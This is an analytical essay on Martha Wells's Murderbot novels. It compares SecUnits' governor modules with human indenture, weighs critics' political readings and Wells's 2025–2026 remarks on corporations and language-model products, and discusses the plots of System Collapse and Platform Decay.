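The resemblance is weaker when it comes to control. Eason calls SecUnits a good investment because they aim better than human guards, don't shoot unnecessarily, and are "disposable and controlled by force, rather than economics". A corporation can keep an indentured miner working by charging him for food and medical care. Murderbot doesn't eat and has no wages to lose, so economic pressure would be useless and the company has to rely on pain. In *Fugitive Telemetry*, Murderbot describes the module as sending a power surge that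 "fries little pieces of our neural tissue". A fast-food worker can quit without being physically punished, though her next job may be no better.

Eason and Wells both think the Rim values a human life slightly above a construct's. But a construct is equipment that somebody paid for, so its owner has some reason to maintain it, while an employer who can hire a replacement the same afternoon loses very little when a worker gets hurt. That doesn't make it better to be property, since an owner can legally scrap a construct.

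The biggest difference is that a firm manufactured Murderbot to do this work. A miner had a life before his indenture and may have a family or a town to go back to afterwards, but Murderbot has no earlier life to return to. Wells told Embedded that Murderbot's makers designed it to interface with humans, and that it learned all its behavior from them because it has never belonged to a society of machines. When it gets free, it has to work out what it wants with a mind that the company built for its own purposes. It also never agreed to any of this, whereas indentured workers did, at least formally.

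These differences matter for the broader political claims critics make about the books. Menendez argues that SecUnits are more profitable when nobody recognizes them as persons, and that corporate capitalism will therefore redefine personhood whenever it needs to. In her view it "can never produce people", and anyone it makes will become a person only outside capitalism and in opposition to it. Her first point fits the Rim well, since a SecUnit that could turn down a contract would be worth much less to its owner. But "never" is too strong as a general rule, because many real countries abolished slavery and remained capitalist. Their employers found other ways to exploit people, but a badly paid employee with legal rights is still much better off than a slave.

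Grossberg takes almost the opposite view of the series. He writes for the Libertarian Futurist Society, which made the first four novellas a joint finalist for its Prometheus Award, and he reads the lecture as a defense of self-ownership and of the principle that nobody may start using force against others. He says the culprits include "lawless corporations using force illegitimately". That describes GrayCris, but the bond company breaks no law by owning Murderbot and renting it out under proper contracts. A libertarian can still condemn the arrangement, because Murderbot never consented to it. Indenture is a harder case for him, since the workers did consent, and he doesn't discuss it. He also leaves out the profit motive, which Wells blamed in 2020 for making constructs intelligent enough to suffer.

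Menendez is more hopeful about what constructs can do for each other. In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot gives a ComfortUnit the code for hacking its governor module, even though the ComfortUnit belongs to the villain and has attacked Murderbot several times. In *Exit Strategy*, it makes the same offer to a CombatUnit, a construct built as a soldier, while the CombatUnit is trying to kill it. Murderbot struggles to find a good argument for free will, and reflects that change is terrifying for someone who has always followed orders. It does better in *Network Effect*, where it needs help from a SecUnit still under corporate control. It sends the SecUnit a long file of its own memories to show what life is like after the module, and includes the code without waiting for an answer. The SecUnit, known as Three, frees itself and immediately offers to help rescue Murderbot.

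Menendez rightly calls this solidarity, though Murderbot was also desperate for help on two of the three occasions. But it depends on the fact that a device controls constructs, and once one of them knows how to disable it, it can send the method to any other in a message. The miners Murderbot used to guard could not free each other like that, because debt is a legal claim. A miner who wanted to help a friend out of debt would have to find the money or help him escape past a SecUnit.

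## Real corporations, AI products and Platform Decay, 2025 to 2026

In earlier interviews, Wells usually talked about the present to explain something in the books, such as the bond company's bad software. In 2025, Clara Moskowitz of Scientific American asked her more directly about real companies and real AI. The television series *Murderbot* was then running on Apple TV+, and Apple had just renewed it for a second season. Brett (2026), in *Review of Murderbot*, credits the series to Paul and Chris Weitz and their production company, Depth of Field. Wells told Wendell in 2026 that the second season will cover the remaining three of the first four novellas.

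### Corporate persons and private Mars plans

Moskowitz said that the Corporation Rim felt even more prescient than it had in 2017. "Yes, disturbingly so," Wells replied. She thought society had been heading this way for 10 or 15 years, and she singled out corporate personhood. In law, this means that a company can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and in the United States it also has some constitutional rights. Wells objected to the idea that a corporation is "somehow more of a person than an actual human individual", which she said shows how bad things can get.

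The law does not go that far, and corporate personhood is useful because it lets people sue companies that have harmed them. But Wells was talking about where the idea could lead, as in the Rim, where the bond company owned Murderbot as property. She added that the far-future setting makes all this less horrific, because readers can think about it without feeling that they are watching the news.

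She was also unhappy that private companies were promoting Mars as an answer to all our problems. She expected the people who went to be "some billionaires and their coterie and their indentured servants", and thought it would be paradise for the billionaires and the reverse for everybody else. She named no company and gave no evidence that anyone plans to use indentured labor. Like the indentured workers in *Rogue Protocol*, settlers on Mars would depend on their employer for food and medical care. They would also depend on it for air, and could not easily go home if they fell out with it.

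Wells said that when corporations take over, the bottom line is profit and the "personal aggrandizement of whoever's running it". She thought this ruled out the serious, careful scientific progress that NASA has made. She slightly overstates the contrast, because private contractors have built much of NASA's hardware, including the Apollo spacecraft. But NASA decided what the spacecraft were for, and it could pay for research that would never make money. The scientists in *All Systems Red* have less freedom, since the point of their survey is to decide whether to bid.

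### AI products

Moskowitz wrote in her introduction to the interview that the books suggest the real threat is "tech companies enslaving robots to drive up profits". This is a reasonable summary of the books, but readers could easily mistake it for Wells's opinion about the present. Wells does not say it in her quoted answers, and it would be a strange fear for her to have now, because she does not think anyone has built a machine with a mind to enslave.

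Wells uses the term "machine intelligence" for a sentient artificial mind such as Murderbot's. She said that ChatGPT is not one and that companies call it artificial intelligence "as a marketing tool". She described a large language model as matching patterns in words, with output that sometimes sounds vaguely as if it is talking to you and sometimes looks bizarre. She thought a real artificial intelligence was probably many years away.

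Moskowitz admitted that she resented AI products but loved fictional AIs. Wells wondered whether that affection had helped "the whole scam of AI" get a foothold, since years of stories may have convinced people that thinking machines already exist. Some users believe their conversations are helping a language model become sentient, which she called a waste of their time. People readily anthropomorphize laptops, phones and anything else that responds to them, and she said corporations exploit this to make money and take people's jobs. She also complained that AI products take in whatever their users are working on or writing. The bond company does much the same with its clients' conversations, although Wells did not draw the comparison.

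Wells's present worry is therefore for human workers and users, while enslaved artificial persons are still fiction. In 2026 she told Wendell about spending a day on the set of *Murderbot*, where she was astonished by how many creative people the show took, including a man who painted pieces of a model gun to look blown up. Wendell said that AI might take jobs like these. Wells agreed, and said that the AI in question was language models that "mostly can't really do what they're purported to be doing".

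This is wrong as a general claim. Language models can write working software and solve difficult mathematics problems, and many programmers rely on them every day. That doesn't show that a model can write a good script or dress a set, which is closer to what Wells and Wendell were discussing.

Her worry about jobs applies even if the models are good, though. A studio might replace people with a poor substitute because it is cheap, much as the Rim gives its contracts to the lowest bidder. The studio would have even more reason to use a good substitute.

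The models' performance also doesn't settle whether any of them is sentient. Wells supported her view partly by pointing to bizarre output, an argument that weakens as the output improves. But skill at mathematics or programming doesn't show that a machine feels anything. Clients in the Rim watch very capable SecUnits at work and still take them for mere machines. Readers know the clients are wrong because Wells made Murderbot conscious and wrote down its thoughts, but nobody can answer the question about a real machine that way.

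### Barish-Estranza and the colonists

The main corporation in the later books is Barish-Estranza, which first appears in *Network Effect*. It has found a lost colony founded about forty years earlier by Adamantine Explorations, a defunct company. According to Alex Brown in Reactor's *Martha Wells Book Club* (2025), Barish-Estranza wants to exploit both the planet's resources and its inhabitants' labor. Alien contamination has infected many of the colonists, who attack the first team Barish-Estranza sends. ART, the research ship, also becomes involved, and its crew and Murderbot's friends try to keep the colonists out of the corporation's control. Brown describes the usual work of ART's crew as "hacking" the Rim's legal contracts.

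*System Collapse* begins soon afterwards, with the colonists still stranded and Barish-Estranza hoping to claim them as salvage. In *Read the Second Chapter of System Collapse by Martha Wells* (2023), an excerpt from the novel, Murderbot imagines a form asking the colonists to answer yes or no to whether they want Barish-Estranza to salvage them and keep them as "corporate contract labor" until they die. In real maritime law, people who save a ship or its cargo can claim a reward from the owners, but the passengers they rescue owe them nothing, whereas Barish-Estranza treats the colonists as part of the cargo.

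A SecUnit can free itself by disabling its governor module, but the colonists need lawyers to keep Barish-Estranza from claiming them. Mensah's colleague Pin-Lee and others are re-creating the colony's original charter so that ART's university can argue that the planet is a sovereign political entity and therefore not salvage. The colonists then mention a second settlement near the pole, which won't be in the charter, so the case needs rewriting. The contamination could also defeat the case. If the team cannot show that the contaminated site can be sealed off, everyone will have to leave the planet, and Barish-Estranza can try to claim them again.

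In a review of *System Collapse* for Reactor, Brown puts "rescuers" in quotation marks and says the corporation has sent mercenaries, who will indenture the colonists by force if necessary. In the opening chapters, the force stays mostly in the background and the two sides are coldly polite. In *Murderbot Returns! Read the First Chapter of System Collapse by Martha Wells* (2023), one of Barish-Estranza's SecUnits destroys a contaminated farm robot that has trapped Ratthi and two members of ART's crew. One of them, Iris, thanks the corporation's people and asks whether they will send a bill. Their sub-supervisor, Dellcourt, chuckles and says he will put it on her creditor's statement. Murderbot explains that this isn't really a joke and that its own side is preparing a counter-bill.

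Dellcourt calls the farm robot "the local inventory". Murderbot's friend Overse thinks Barish-Estranza's staff always look as if they are working out what they could sell you for. When Iris thanks the SecUnit as well, Dellcourt is startled, because he doesn't expect anyone to thank equipment, and tells her, "It's a SecUnit." He isn't cruel to anybody in this scene, and Murderbot considers him one of the smart ones.

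The publisher jokes in the novel's blurb that if an ethical corporation exists, Murderbot has yet to find it. Adamantine may have come closest. It disguised the colony's communications equipment as boulders because it wanted the finished colony to look pretty. Murderbot finds this more depressing than if Adamantine had done a bad job and meant to abandon the colonists, though it can't say why. Perhaps it is because good intentions made so little difference, since once Adamantine was gone, another corporation could claim its colonists.

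Barish-Estranza eventually has to give up its claim to the planet. By then some of its own people have tried to assassinate Supervisor Leonide, the executive in charge of the operation, and she has started helping Murderbot's side.

### *Platform Decay*

*Platform Decay*, published in May 2026, takes place on a torus, a station that encircles a planet. Murderbot goes to rescue three members of Mensah's family: her spouse Farai, her young daughter Sofi, and Farai's mother, Naja. Barish-Estranza detained them while they were traveling. The fan site Winter Is Coming says the corporation seized them illegally and was trying to force them into indentured servitude.

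Much of the misery on the torus comes from bad transport and has little to do with kidnapping. The sections are badly connected, the train that runs around the torus won't stop unless enough people are waiting, and the station bathrooms don't work. Wells told Wendell that she had been traveling a lot and had put her frustration into the book, along with her anger at having to use a car in Texas. Wendell blamed Southwest Airlines for lobbying against a Texas rail system. Wells did not comment on the airline, but said the lack of trains drives her crazy.

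From the torus, Murderbot can see the planet below, which has been "mined to extinction, mined nearly to pieces". Munro (2026), in *PLATFORM DECAY by Martha Wells (BOOK REVIEW)*, quotes the passage and compares it with a remark by the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes, who wished he could annex the planets. Munro calls Rhodes an ideological forerunner of Elon Musk, which is more specific than anything Wells said about Mars. Wells deliberately left the planet's history open. Its inhabitants may have destroyed it to build the torus, or the torus may have begun as a refuge while somebody else was destroying the planet.

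Barish-Estranza does not control the whole torus. Munro notes that the torus has many fairly autonomous regions, where protests and strikes seem possible, if not always effective. Wells told Byrd that the worse a place there felt, the more signs of community it had.

The corporation behaves much worse in *Platform Decay* than in *System Collapse*. Its forces attack in a train station among ordinary travelers, and Murderbot realizes that if they "aren't bothering to hide anymore", whoever is in charge no longer cares about plausible deniability. Smart Bitches, Trashy Books' *Platform Decay by Martha Wells* quotes the line and finds it familiar. In conversation with Wells, Wendell suggested that corporations stop hiding because they are "just going to pay the fine". Wells agreed and added that they don't care how many people get killed.

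This is a change from the first four novellas, in which GrayCris and the bond company were both afraid of what they might lose. GrayCris went to great lengths to hide its crimes, and the bond company protected its clients because their deaths would cost it money. A corporation that can make more from an attack than it will pay in fines can treat the fines as another expense. The bystanders in the station have even less protection than the scientists in *All Systems Red*, because nobody has insured them.

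Barish-Estranza's infighting may make this worse. Wells described something like a restructuring, in which groups inside the corporation are turning against each other. A manager who wins such a struggle benefits personally while the corporation pays the fine, so the manager has little reason to be careful.

### Leonide's deal

Leonide shows readers some of life at the top of a corporation, of which the early novellas showed almost nothing. Wells told Wendell that she had meant Leonide to appear only in *Network Effect*. In that book, according to SuperSummary, Murderbot and its colleague Arada meet Leonide to find out what she knows about the colony. Wells then thought it would be fun to bring her back, and *Platform Decay* needed a character who already knew Mensah to set the plot going.

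John the Librarian's *Book Review* (2026) says that Barish-Estranza kidnapped the family in retaliation for Mensah's role on the colonists' planet, but Wells gave a different motive. Leonide has no great reason for revenge, since Mensah's people helped her escape, but she now needs their help again. Her own colleagues have become dangerous, and Wells reasoned that Leonide might trust only people outside the corporate system, who hurt others only in self-defense. Leonide therefore uses the family as a lure. When Murderbot arrives, she takes credit for their release and asks it to get five people off the torus, including her two children.

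Wendell observed that for Leonide everything is a deal and a contract. Wells thought people have to operate this way under that system, without much emotion, but she was clear that this didn't excuse them. She called them "terrible people", even though they have families they want to protect. She compared them to people in the news who are nice to their own children and then do something terrible to somebody else. She also mentioned "depraved indifference", a legal term for extreme disregard of other people's lives, which she knew from the TV series *Law & Order*.

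Leonide had another way to survive, so it doesn't seem harsh to call her terrible. She trusted Mensah's people with her children, and Wells imagined her thinking that even if everything went wrong and they kept the children, the children would at least be safe with Mensah. Leonide could have asked for help, but she preferred to have leverage, so she put another woman's child at risk of a labor camp. Wells said that Leonide was never going to let the worst happen to the family "unless she had to".

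Leonide is killed before she can find out whether the deal worked. Her older daughter, Janity, has told her father, Tillweather, what was going on, because she assumed that he already knew and would never hurt the family. Tillweather, another Barish-Estranza supervisor, has the children captured, and three adults who were with them die. Wells said that not hurting your own family ought to be a low bar for a parent. Leonide's refusal to hurt hers is about the only moral difference between her and Tillweather that the plot reveals. Murderbot and Farai rescue the children, and Janity refuses to go with her father.

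Wendell also remarked on how easily people can disappear in the world of the series, and said the same was happening in ours. Wells answered that it has been around for ages, and that human trafficking "used to be more illegal" than it now seems to be. Trafficking is still a crime, so she presumably meant that governments had become less serious about stopping it.

### Three

Murderbot spends *Platform Decay* protecting a small group of people. Wells told Byrd that Murderbot has little interest in activism or fixing big problems, and mostly wants to keep the people it cares about safe. Some readers have complained that it isn't leading a SecUnit revolution. Wells told Wendell that its anxiety makes it unsuited to that, and that it is "looking for a really easy job".

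Three, the SecUnit that Murderbot helped to free in *Network Effect*, is the more sociable of the two. It believed the two SecUnits it used to work with were its friends. This baffled Murderbot, and Wells isn't sure whether they were. She first imagined Three as a friend or sidekick for Murderbot, but decided this was too close to things she had already written. In *Platform Decay*, Three is supposed to support the rescue, but it wanders off across the torus and gives every SecUnit it can find the code for disabling a governor module.

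Wendell said Three's destiny was to be a "union organizer", and Wells agreed that it probably was. The phrase fits Three's temperament better than its actions so far. Union members usually keep their jobs and bargain together for better conditions, but a SecUnit under a governor module can't bargain, and once it has disabled the module, it has every reason to leave. Three is helping individuals escape, and nothing yet suggests that they will make demands together. In Wendell's account, one of them starts by bouncing around the torus, exploring. But Wells thought that when this SecUnit met Murderbot, it must at least have realized that Three was telling the truth and that there were others like it.

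Murderbot's part in that meeting is less heroic. In a passage quoted in The Frumious Consortium's *Platform Decay by Martha Wells* (2026), Murderbot threatens to tear the SecUnit apart if it ruins the rescue, and tells it to get out. Murderbot also sends the SecUnit code for fooling weapons scanners, taking over cameras and drones, and walking like a human, and orders it to find different clothes. The SecUnit, which was freed by Three's code, will need this code to stay free. Having company also helps. When Murderbot is later traveling with the family, Farai points out that the people hunting rogue SecUnits expect them to be alone.

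Wells gave two slightly different accounts of Three's behavior. She said it plans this sort of thing more than Murderbot does, but also that it has trouble with impulse control, because someone who has never been allowed to make decisions hasn't learned to recognize a bad idea. The second account fits *Platform Decay* better. Three abandons its part in a rescue involving children, and it cannot know what the armed SecUnits will do once they are free. But if it had waited for a convenient moment, most of them would probably have stayed where they were.

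Murderbot and ART are both annoyed. In the exchange Munro quotes, Three says that ART's drone is angry with it for not following the plan. Murderbot replies that this is "a you problem", and Three asks hopefully whether it could be a "we problem".
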